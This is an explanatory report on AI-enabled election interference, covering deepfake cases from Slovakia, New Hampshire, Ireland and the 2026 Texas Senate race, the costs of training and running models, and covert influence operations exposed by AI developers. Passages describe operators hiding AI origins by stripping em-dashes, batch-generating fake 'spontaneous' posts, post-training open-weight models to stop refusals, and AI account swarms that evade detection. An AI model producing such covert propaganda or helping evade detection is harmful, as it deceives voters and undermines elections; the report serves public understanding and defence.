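# AI-enabled election interference: how realistic the threat is, and how it depends on access to computing power

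## What is AI-enabled election interference, and where does computing power come in?

AI-enabled election interference is the use of artificial intelligence in a deceptive or illegitimate attempt to change how people vote, whether they vote, how officials count the votes, or whether the public believes the result. It can come from abroad or from within the country. Attackers either try to influence voters with false stories, fake accounts and invented recordings, or try to break into the computer systems that register voters and count ballots.

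Discussions of AI-enabled election interference constantly refer to two technologies, large language models and deepfakes. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. By repeating that prediction, it can write an article, hold a conversation or produce computer code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs, and someone can use one to invent the opinions of a thousand voters who don't exist. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or imagery that shows a person, such as a candidate, saying or doing something they didn't.

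### Where campaigning ends and interference begins

A campaign that uses an LLM to draft its emails is not interfering in an election. The campaign of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York in 2026, released an AI-generated ad about a Tooth Fairy who didn't have enough money to pay children. That wasn't interference either, because no viewer will mistake the ad for news footage.

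Other ads from the same season are harder to classify. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes a series from Senate Leadership Fund, an outside spending group aligned with Senate Republicans. The ads show deepfakes of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, getting beauty treatments. They carry no notice that AI made them, and Georgia law does not require one. A viewer could easily mistake the footage for real, so it seems fair to call the ads deceptive. But their sponsor is a domestic political group, they are lawful, and mocking Ossoff's reported spending on hair and makeup is ordinary campaign behavior.

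Deceptive but lawful ads of this kind fall between campaigning and interference, and they should be counted separately. Counting them with covert foreign operations makes interference look far more common than it is, while leaving them out misses a good deal of the deception that voters encounter.

The law is not much help in drawing the line, because the same video can be legal or criminal depending on the state and how close the election is. No federal statute specifically regulates AI in political ads. More than 30 states have some rule that applies, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most of these rules require a label, some forbid realistic impersonation meant to deceive voters, and most exempt satire. Courts have overturned laws in California and Hawaii that lacked such an exemption. Minnesota bans unauthorized deepfakes of candidates,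 even labeled ones, if the intent is to injure the candidate or influence the election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. The Texas ban covers only the 30 days before an election, the television station KEYT reported.

In March 2026 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an AI-made video of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. In the video, the fake Talarico recites the candidate's old social media posts and adds made-up comments admiring them. The words "AI-generated" appear on the screen, but viewers can't tell from this label which lines Talarico wrote and which the ad made up. *Prohibiting AI Election Interference* (Balderree, 2026), a draft proposal for Utah law, offers a more precise standard than whether AI was used. It would prohibit a deepfake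 in the 45 days before an election if a reasonable person would believe it is real, the person it depicts did not consent, and its maker intends to injure a candidate or influence the result.

Official definitions of interference also differ, which causes confusion. *Executive Order 13848* (2018), published in the Federal Register, authorizes US sanctions for foreign interference. It covers "any covert, fraudulent, deceptive, or unlawful actions or attempted actions" by a foreign government or its agents with the purpose or effect of influencing the election, altering its result or reported result, or undermining public confidence in it. This definition includes both routes and failed attempts, but excludes domestic actors.

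Lawrence Norden and Kate Lurie of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, define interference more narrowly in The Fulcrum's *Foreign Influence vs. Foreign Interference in Elections*, as disrupting the people and systems that run an election. They call attempts to sway voters "influence". US federal agencies have separated the two since 2020. An official who reports "no interference" in this sense may therefore be describing an election in which several governments ran propaganda campaigns, as Norden and Lurie say was the case in 2020. The broad sense covers both disruption and persuasion, by domestic as well as foreign actors. It suits AI better because both kinds of actor can use the same tools for either purpose.

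### Who does it

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers now see domestic politicians and parties, as well as foreign states, as major drivers of disinformation. Foreign states get most of the attention, usually Russia, Iran and China in American cases.

Hired or covertly funded firms also try to influence elections. In 2024, US prosecutors charged two Russian nationals with laundering money to fund an American company that produced content in line with Russian interests. News reports identified the company as Tenet Media. Some attempts are the work of one person. Before a 2024 primary, a political consultant used AI to imitate President Biden's voice in a phone message that discouraged people from voting.

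These actors differ widely in money, staff and fear of prosecution. Cheap tools probably matter most to those who could never afford the older ones. The best record of what the older tools cost comes from 2016.

### The Russian campaign of 2016

Russia interfered in the 2016 US presidential election "in sweeping and systematic fashion", according to *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election* (Mueller, 2019). Mueller, the special counsel who led the federal investigation, identified two main operations.

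The Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg, ran social media accounts in the names of invented Americans, bought ads and staged rallies. By early 2016 it was favoring Donald Trump over Hillary Clinton. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, broke into the email accounts and networks of Clinton's campaign and party, stole hundreds of thousands of documents, and released them through fictitious online personas and WikiLeaks. The GRU's operation began with hacking, but it belongs to the voter route because it aimed to influence what voters read.

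Russian intelligence also got into state and local election systems, including voter registration databases. The Department of Homeland Security assessed that it did not reach the systems that count votes, according to the article in The Fulcrum.

The agency employed hundreds of people to do this, from inventors of personas to technical support, on a budget of millions of dollars a year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies for Scheme* (2018). More than 80 worked on the American project in July 2016. In a separate case, the department alleged that the wider Russian program that included the agency had a proposed budget of over $35 million for January 2016 to June 2018, though only part of that was for the United States. The agency spent far less on Facebook ads, buying about 3,500 for roughly $100,000, according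 to Lawfare's *What the Mueller Report Tells Us About Russian Influence Operations*.

### From content to result

An attempt to influence voters must succeed at several steps before it can change who wins. AI helps much more with some steps than with others.

| Link | What has to happen | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Made | Someone produces the text, image or recording | Much cheaper |
| Distributed | Accounts, websites or ads carry it | Cheaper for fake accounts, not for airtime |
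| Seen | Voters come across it | Little |
| Believed | Some of them accept it | Perhaps something, through better persuasion |
| Remembered | The effect lasts until voting day | Nothing directly |
| Acted on | They vote differently, stay home or turn out | Nothing directly |
| Numerous enough | The changed votes exceed the margin | Only through gains at earlier links |

The success rates of the links multiply, so one weak link can ruin the whole attempt. In an invented example, a false story reaches a million voters, a tenth of them believe it, half of those still believe it on election day, and one in fifty of those votes differently because of it, which changes 1,000 votes. Writing ten versions of the story instead of one changes more votes only if the extra versions reach new people or convince more of those already reached.

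The best data on the middle links also come from 2016. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) matched repeated surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that appeared in their feeds. By its estimate, at least 32 million US users could have seen posts from the Russian accounts, but 1% of the users in the sample accounted for 70% of the exposures. Strong Republicans, who mostly needed no persuading to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed held about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

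Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. This is strong evidence about one platform, but the study was not an experiment and did not cover Facebook. It also could not measure the effect of the stolen emails, because those reached many people through ordinary news coverage.

Schroeder and colleagues think AI could fix some of what went wrong in the Russian operation. They argue that its reliance on human staff limited its cost, its pace and how fast it could learn from its mistakes. Generative tools can produce more propaganda without making it less credible, and they can cheaply produce falsehoods that readers rate as more human-like than human writing.

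Schroeder and colleagues worry most about the "swarm", a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, coordinate while varying what they write, adapt to reactions in real time, and need little supervision. One operator might run thousands. A swarm could evade older detection methods, which look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. It could also test huge numbers of message variants and spread the ones that work. If so, AI would help operators distribute messages, and possibly get people to believe them, as well as produce them. But much of this is projection, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms are designed and moderated.

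AI can make a political video for very little, but it is still expensive for the sponsor to put it in front of people. Solender reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms by October 11, with $137 million spent on them. That is an average of over $600,000 per ad, most of which presumably went on airtime.

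### Three tests of "realistic"

When people call AI interference a realistic threat, they may mean any of three things:

1. Someone attempts it.
2. It measurably changes minds, turnout or election systems.
3. It could change a result, or whether people accept the result.

Evidence for the first is often quoted as evidence for the third, but the 2016 campaign shows that the two can differ widely. The campaign easily passes the first test, and under the American sanctions order an attempt is enough to count as interference.

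The record on the second test is mixed. The intruders got into registration databases, but Eady and colleagues detected no effect from the Twitter campaign. On the third, the Justice Department did not allege that the agency's conduct altered the outcome, and the Federal Register text of the 2018 order states that there was no evidence of a foreign power ever altering the outcome or vote count of a US election. This lack of evidence does not show that outcomes were unchanged, particularly in the case of the leaked emails.

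The third test includes acceptance of the result because an election can fail with no votes altered if enough of the losing side believes the winners cheated. AI might contribute to that even if no fake convinces anyone, through the "liar's dividend", the advantage a politician gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake.

### Models and computing power

Computing power used for AI, or compute, is measured in chips and the hours they run, or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The argument that influence over elections grows with compute needs care, because developers and users consume compute at three stages, and different people often pay for each.

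Training compute is the computing power a developer uses once to create a model. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training text well. Further training after that main run, called post-training, shapes whether the model follows instructions, what it refuses, and how persuasive it is. Inference compute is the computing power used each time the model runs, and it grows with the amount of text the model reads and writes.

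Training a model takes far more compute than using it to write a post. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and running the model takes about two per parameter for every token read or written. Training a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, therefore needs about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Writing a 100-word post, or some 130 tokens, needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP. The training run uses as much compute as writing about 350 billion posts.

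A propagandist can use a model that somebody else has already paid to train. One option is to use a company's model through its website or paid service, where the company can watch for abuse and close accounts. The other is to use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer then can't see what users do with the model or cut them off, and users can do their own post-training, including training that stops the model from refusing requests.

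Each kind of compute affects a different part of the chain. More training, or better post-training, might make a model more convincing, which matters when voters are deciding what to believe. More inference compute allows more posts, more fake accounts and longer conversations. Neither gets voters to look at the content. Getting voters' attention is less of a problem for a company whose chatbot millions of them already consult.

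## What did AI do in the elections of 2023 to 2026?

### Slovakia and New Hampshire

The first deepfake that many people credited with swinging a national election was an audio recording from Slovakia. It appeared online on September 28, 2023, two days before the parliamentary vote. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seems to discuss with the journalist Monika Tódová how to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both denied the conversation took place, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Nobody has publicly identified the maker.

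The recording came out during Slovakia's pre-election quiet period, when media and politicians have to stop campaigning, so its targets could do little to answer it. Facebook's rules on manipulated media were little help because at the time they covered doctored video but not audio.

Smer, the party of Robert Fico, won with 23% of the vote, and Fico became prime minister. Progressive Slovakia came second with 18%. Exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, but the recording can't explain the gap between the polls and the result, although some commentators took the gap as a sign that it had worked. Exit pollsters interview people who have just voted, and the recording had been online for two days by election day, so the polls already reflected any votes it had changed.

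Nearly 150,000 votes separated the two parties, which is a lot for one recording to move in two days. Even if Šimečka's party had come first, he would not have been guaranteed the government, since Fico needed two coalition partners to form one. *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, 2024) argues that the story of a deepfake swinging the election ignores why Slovaks were receptive to the recording, including low trust in institutions and politicians who spread disinformation themselves. Nobody measured the recording's effect, though, so it could have cost Šimečka some votes.

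On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people received a phone call in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for November, as if voting in the primary would keep them from voting then. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, had paid a magician $150 to make the audio, and the magician said it took him less than 20 minutes. The caller ID showed the number of a former state party chair who was supporting Biden, so the call appeared to come from Biden's own side.

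The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. Biden's name was not on the ballot because of a dispute over the primary calendar, so his supporters had to write it in. He still won with about 64% of the vote, roughly 50,000 votes ahead of the runner-up, Dean Phillips. He would have won even if every recipient had been a supporter who stayed home because of the call. Kramer, who had done paid work for Phillips, said he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI. Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing of the call.

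The call affected regulators more than it could have affected the primary. Within weeks the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that existing restrictions on artificial voices in automated calls also cover AI voices. It later fined Kramer $6 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

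### Romania's annulled election

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending and campaigned mostly on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on December 6, two days before the runoff.

Lists of AI's effects on elections often include Romania's annulled 2024 presidential election. The court's reasons for annulling it included the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, in breach of electoral law. But the intelligence documents that Romania's president had declassified two days before the ruling mostly describe paid and coordinated promotion of one candidate, Călin Georgescu. About 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Influencers promoted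 Georgescu for money, and a single TikTok user paid out about $381,000 in a month. Romanian journalists later reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had funded one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping him.

All of this takes money, organization and a lot of accounts, but not a language model or a deepfake. Some accounts may have posted AI-written comments, but the documents did not establish that this made a difference. TikTok's recommendation algorithm is also a kind of AI, and it presumably spread Georgescu's videos widely, but it sorts every candidate's videos. Blaming "AI" for the outcome in that sense would mean blaming it for almost everything that happens on social media.

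It is also unclear how much of Georgescu's support was artificial. Polls in early 2025 put him at around 40%, even though the allegations were widely known by then. The authorities barred him from the rerun, which Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won in May 2025. Among elections between 2023 and 2026, Romania's is probably where online manipulation came closest to deciding who held power. The case is weak evidence about generative AI, because the same campaign could have run without it.

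### How much AI was there in the elections of 2024?

Several groups have tried to count cases of AI-enabled election interference, because famous cases are a poor guide to how common it is. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reviewed 112 national elections from January 2023 onward and identified interference in 19 of them. Its researchers then examined the European votes of mid-2024 in more detail and found 16 viral AI fakes or pieces of AI disinformation during the UK general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. The institute found almost no evidence that any of this had affected the results, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?* (2024).

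Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 uses of AI that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they reported finding no intent to deceive in 39 of the cases, or half. For example, journalists in Venezuela used AI newsreaders to protect human ones from arrest by the government.

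In Indonesia's election, the political party Golkar also used AI openly. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the party made an AI-generated video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. The party's deputy chairman posted the video himself. Viewers may have found it moving or disgusting, but few can have thought Suharto was alive. The presidential candidate Golkar backed, Suharto's former son-in-law Prabowo Subianto, won.

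Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what the deceptive half of their cases would have cost to produce without AI, and it was usually not much. An impersonator can record a fake phone call and anyone who knows Photoshop can doctor a picture, so few of these attempts depended on AI. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, kept a database of false claims about the 2024 election, in which "cheap fakes", such as a real photograph with a false caption, outnumbered AI fakes by about seven to one. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners rated during that year's major elections.

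American journalists came to similar conclusions at the end of the year. Tech Brew's *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* (2024) found little clear evidence of an impact, though some of the experts it consulted thought it was too early to know. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* recalls that, in preparation, sixteen states had passed laws on AI in campaigns and the federal agency that supports election officials had published a toolkit for dealing with fabricated information.

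All these counts leave out fakes good enough to pass as real and most of what people send one another in private, because researchers can only count what they can see and recognize as AI. In India, Michigan Public spoke to a trader in Jaipur whose friends had forwarded him AI-made political memes, but nobody knows how many such messages there were. Counting viral items also doesn't measure their effect, since one well-timed fake might have more influence than twenty that people laugh at. Still, it seems unlikely that a large wave of effective fakes went unnoticed in a year when so many journalists and researchers were looking for one.

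Sources also disagree about why 2024 was so quiet, which affects what to expect in later elections. VICE said the fakes weren't good enough. If that is right, the finding won't hold for long, because the tools have improved enormously since. Kapoor and Narayanan think the limit is demand, because people share false stories that suit what they already believe, and crude fakes are enough for that. On their view, better fakes should not change much.

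Felix Simon and Sacha Altay take a similar view in *Don't Panic Yet*, another review for the Knight Institute. They argue that social, economic and personal factors influence how people vote more than AI content does, and that the alarm about AI fits an old pattern of panics over new technology. They also worry that this alarm distracts from more serious threats to elections, such as keeping eligible people from voting.

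A third explanation is that campaigns held back from using AI. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group in Washington, found that campaigns in 2024 were wary of generative AI because they expected the press and the public to react badly (reported in Tuquero, 2026, *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*). If that was the main reason AI played a limited role in 2024, its role would grow once campaigns became less wary.

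### Fake candidates in 2025

The clearest case of a hoax in 2025 came from Ireland. A few days before the presidential election of October 24, a video appeared on Facebook that imitated a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. In it, a fake version of Catherine Connolly, the left-wing candidate leading in the polls, announced that she was withdrawing, and fake versions of real RTÉ journalists reported the news. The video, unlike a mocking attack ad, presented a false claim as fact, which would give her supporters a reason to stay at home.

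The claim was plausible because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had pulled out less than three weeks earlier. But it was easy to disprove, since Connolly could say that she was still running. She did so at once, the Irish press covered the story, and Meta removed the video within hours. It is not publicly known who made the video. Connolly won with 63% of the vote, so the hoax can't have kept many of her supporters at home, though, as in Slovakia, nobody measured whether it stopped any from voting.

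American campaigns were also getting less cautious. In Virginia, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor, John Reid, debated an AI version of his Democratic opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she declined to debate him in person, according to Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). In the race for mayor of New York City, Andrew Cuomo's campaign posted a deepfake ad against Zohran Mamdani and soon deleted it. Hashmi and Mamdani both won. The Virginia stunt deceived few people, since its point was that Hashmi had refused to come. But in both cases a well-known candidate put his own name to an AI likeness of his opponent, and the next year that became common.

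### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The best figures on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms come from the Wesleyan Media Project, which had detected less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the whole 2024 campaign. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reported $19.7 million by late May, and 20 of the 33 ads it had found had first appeared since the beginning of April. The total rose quickly after that.

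| Count published or running to | AI ads | Spending | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Ads from Democratic or liberal sponsors | Ads with an AI notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The October ads ran in 34 states, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a final spending figure of $187 million and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

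The Wesleyan Media Project's staff find AI ads by following news reports about them, searching for ads that carry an AI notice, and watching for AI imagery as they code ordinary political advertising, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). They take the spending on each ad from estimates by AdImpact, a commercial tracking firm. The project covers broadcast television, streaming television and digital ads. Videos that spread for free on social media add nothing to the total, however many people see them.

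The method surely misses a lot. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in May that the team could catch obvious deepfakes but missed subtler uses. His example of an obvious deepfake was an ad from the Maine governor's race that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

Changes in method also affected the trends. In May the project's coders had only just begun to look for AI, so the list depended mostly on news reports and on the notices themselves, which made it more likely to include ads with notices. Better detection of unlabeled ads therefore probably explains part of the fall from 48% to 27% and part of the growth in the total. The rest is too large to explain this way, especially since spending rose by more than $50 million between early September and October 11, when coders were already at work.

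In the September count, sponsors also spent more on the average ad without a notice (roughly $550,000) than on the average ad with one (roughly $350,000). Ads without a notice made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending. Sponsors may prefer not to label the ads they care most about, or some expensive races may be in states that don't require a label.

Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, attributes the partisan gap to attitudes toward AI. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, that Republican voters are more likely to accept an AI ad because Republican leaders, above all President Trump, have championed AI. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Tuquero that the Trump administration makes the practice seem normal by using AI imagery in its regular communication.

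Both explanations fit the record on visible fakes. But in a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83% of political professionals said they used AI tools at work at least weekly, up from 59% a year before. According to Greenwood, more Republicans than Democrats reported daily use, but many of the 83% could still be Democrats. If Democratic firms use AI mainly for scripts, voiceovers and data analysis, the project's coders will rarely notice. So the gap between the parties is probably smaller in AI use than in AI ads.

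The project counts any ad made at least partly with AI toward the $187 million, so the total does not measure deception. Rogelberg notes that the AI content can be anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness. Many ads with likenesses are plainly jokes. In New York, Bruce Blakeman's campaign for governor circulated videos of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Mamdani gardening together while plotting to raise the cost of living. In Ohio, an artificial Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for Senate, ate the leftover cake at a birthday party. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) suggests that getting people to watch and share such ads may have become as important as changing their minds.

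Spending on detected AI ads was also small compared with the rest of campaign advertising. Between September 8 and September 27, campaigns and outside groups spent over $112 million on ads in the Texas Senate race and close to $500 million on Senate races nationally, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). The AI ads that researchers detected nationwide over the whole campaign cost less than twice the Texas figure. AI ads went from almost nothing to a regular part of American campaigning in a single cycle, but as far as anyone can detect, the great majority of ads that voters saw were still conventional.

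### The deepfakes of James Talarico

That Texas race produced the best-documented deepfakes of the year. They targeted James Talarico, a 37-year-old Democratic state representative and seminary student who often quotes scripture. His Republican opponent was Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general.

The Senate Republicans' campaign committee had started in March with the video of a fake Talarico reading his old posts. The Express Tribune counted it among the first of a wave of realistic deepfake ads that campaigns were running ahead of November. In June, a conservative nonprofit called Citizens for Sanity published six more ads within several days. In one, Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. In another, he is a disheveled street preacher with a sign that reads "God is nonbinary". The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm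 election campaigns* (2026) reported that the group spent six figures on the campaign with the singing Talarico.

Tuquero found in Meta's public ad library that the ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22. An impression is one appearance on one screen, so the same person can be counted several times. Even if each impression had gone to a different one of Texas's more than 18 million registered voters, fewer than one in ten would have seen any of the ads on Facebook. The ads also ran on X, and Tuquero reports that the song had millions of views online, but view counts don't measure how many of the viewers could vote in Texas.

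Tuquero, a fact-checker, compared the ads with Talarico's statements, and most of them start from something he did say. He once said that the southern border should be like a front porch, with a giant welcome mat and a lock on the door. In the ad, he rolls out the mat for a cheering group of armed, tattooed men, and there is no lock. In a 2023 interview, he said that he loved the transgender children who came to the state capitol to speak for themselves. The song turns this into a wish to change "the gender of all your offspring", although Talarico had said in an interview on June 8 that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

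Political attackers have long cut quotes short. Paxton and other critics had for some time been quoting Talarico's remark about a welcome mat without the part about a lock before the AI version came out. AI added a lifelike scene of Talarico acting out the distorted version. Adrian Shelley, Texas director of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told Tuquero that this would once have taken a movie studio, and that few campaigns would have bothered for a result that viewers could still recognize as fake.

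Some of the fakes cost almost nothing to distribute. On June 9, Texas Governor Greg Abbott posted a picture of what looked like a female version of Talarico. Google's chatbot Gemini indicated that someone had used Google's AI to generate or edit most or all of it.

Paxton's campaign joined in by early September, with an ad in which Talarico sits at a desk and rewrites the Bible with a crayon. He inserts six genders into the creation story and adds a portrait of himself wearing a crown. News reports disagree about how much of his monologue was invented. Rogelberg calls it fabricated, while Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) describes it as a combination of real remarks, partly reworded and taken out of context. Axios' account is more specific and probably closer to the truth. An ad like this is harder to answer than a pure invention, because the candidate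 has to explain which parts he said and what he meant by them instead of just denying that he said it.

It is hard to say how many people saw the crayon ad. Paxton spent almost nothing on advertising between September 8 and September 27, apart from about $800,000 in coordination with his party, and outside groups paid for 82.5% of the ads in the race. News coverage and sharing may have brought the crayon ad as many viewers as airtime did.

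Texas's ban on deepfakes covers only the 30 days before an election, so it did not apply to the June ads or to the crayon ad when it was released. Zelly Martin, who studies communication at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that much of the damage would already have happened before the ban began.

Talarico's campaign made an issue of the fakes. He called them lies and pointed out that he had tried to ban deepfakes through legislation. In an October ad, he walks through a dim warehouse full of television sets playing the attacks on him. He denies the accusations one by one, then says he doesn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another ad attacks Paxton over data centers and carries the notice "Made by humans, not AI". In *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, Shuham (2026) describes this as a wider Democratic strategy of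 avoiding AI ads and presenting the Republican ones as evidence that Republicans don't care about the truth.

### Did the deepfakes hurt Talarico?

Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988, as Cobler (2026) reported on election night in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*. Nobody knows how he would have done without the deepfakes, so his win doesn't show that they failed.

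Suppose that the ads lowered Talarico's vote share by two percentage points and that Paxton's reputation raised it by five. Talarico would have won comfortably even though the ads worked as intended. *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026) lists several things that helped him, including moderate Republicans' unease about Paxton's scandals, enthusiasm among younger voters, and his appeal to churchgoers. Any of these could have hidden a real loss from the ads. The same reasoning applies when the target loses, so neither Talarico's victory nor Šimečka's defeat in Slovakia shows whether deepfakes work.

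Attackers also choose their targets. A campaign has little reason to pay for a deepfake of someone who is going to lose anyway, so fakes will tend to target strong candidates. This may be why so many of the well-known targets won: Biden in New Hampshire, Connolly in Ireland, Hashmi, Mamdani and Talarico. Their wins don't show that being the subject of a deepfake helps a candidate. In the Republican primary for Kentucky's fourth congressional district, deepfake ads attacked both Thomas Massie, who held the seat, and his challenger Ed Gallrein, according to a Louisville Public Media report that Tuquero cites. Gallrein won, so the same race could be counted as a success or a failure for deepfakes.

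How much AI contributed to any effect is also unclear, because Texans heard the same accusations against Talarico in speeches, conventional ads and the news. If some of them came to believe that he wanted open borders, the shortened quote may have convinced them, even without the deepfake of him rolling out a mat. To isolate AI's effect, a researcher would have to show the deepfake to one random group of voters and a conventional ad with the same message to another, then compare how they vote. Nobody appears to have done this for the Texas ads.

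The ads might have helped Talarico. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Axios that Paxton was taking an unnecessary risk, because distrust of AI is one of the few things that left and right share. She said he would have done better to use the quotes alone. Greenwood reports that in an October survey by the foundation of the consultants' association, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. After the election, the journalist Jerry Seib argued in a column that some negative ads in 2026 had backfired (excerpted in Political Wire's *Do Attack Ads Work Anymore?*, 2026).

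This evidence is only suggestive. Seib was writing about negative ads in general, and he was reasoning from results, which has the problems just described. The survey recorded what voters find acceptable, but people can disapprove of an ad and still think less of its target. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that someone who watches a public figure do something bad may keep the negative feeling even while knowing that the video is fake. The ads may have lost Talarico votes or won him some, but nobody has measured either effect, so the net result is unknown.

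The ads visibly changed the campaign itself. Ridout and Martin both warned that candidates would have to spend their time correcting falsehoods instead of presenting their own plans, and in October Talarico was running an ad to tell Texans that he was not a member of the Chinese Communist Party. But the fakes also gave him a simple way to call his opponent dishonest, and he seems to have thought that message was worth paying to broadcast.

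## How do covert influence operations use AI, and whom do they reach?

The people behind a covert influence operation hide their involvement, unlike Paxton's campaign, which ran its deepfake of Talarico openly. Outsiders therefore usually learn of an operation only after somebody exposes it. AI developers now do much of the exposing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the rival model Claude, look for customers who use their models for covert propaganda, close their accounts, and publish reports on some of the cases.

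AI developers can see parts of an influence operation that social media companies can't. Facebook sees a fake post once it is up, while OpenAI can read the instructions, or prompts, used to produce it. OpenAI can also read prompts for work that never appears online, such as a memo to the boss. But according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can't directly observe an operation once it goes live, so its investigators rely on public sources and on other companies and researchers to find out who saw the material.

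Both companies grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 means the activity stayed on one platform and real people did not pick it up. Category 3 means it reached several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 means mainstream news outlets carried it. The scale measures how far material spreads, so an operation can reach Category 4 without changing anyone's mind.

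### What operators use AI for

Covert influence operations use AI mostly to write and translate text, including articles and bulk comments. In one of the nine operations that Anthropic describes, someone in Kenya asked Claude for tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous opinions. In another, a single person in Bangladesh wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py", which had Claude write 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 prompts for an image generator at a time. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, meant for livestreams to rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024.

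Operators also use AI to hide where they come from. Russians have asked ChatGPT to write English with no trace of Russian. Some operators tell the model to leave out em-dashes, because readers take them as a sign of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an article on a Ghanaian news site in which someone had deleted the em-dashes and left the text garbled.

An operation that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake local news sites. The articles carried the bylines of invented reporters. More than 250 fake accounts on X, many with AI-generated faces, promoted the articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Anthropic saw little sign that real people engaged with them and rated the operation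 Category 2.

The least visible use is office work. In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker who ran the output of a pro-Russian radio station had Claude write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operators scored the staff's articles using criteria Claude had written, then asked it which staff to keep and which to dismiss. Administrative tasks like these may account for a good part of what AI saves an operation, since many of the people who worked for Russia's Internet Research Agency did something other than write posts.

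People still choose the target and the message, find the money, and get the material published. The Kenyan operator had decided on the political line before using Claude. Large operations also still need staff. OpenAI closed the account of a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had used the model to polish reports that mentioned 300 operators in one province alone.

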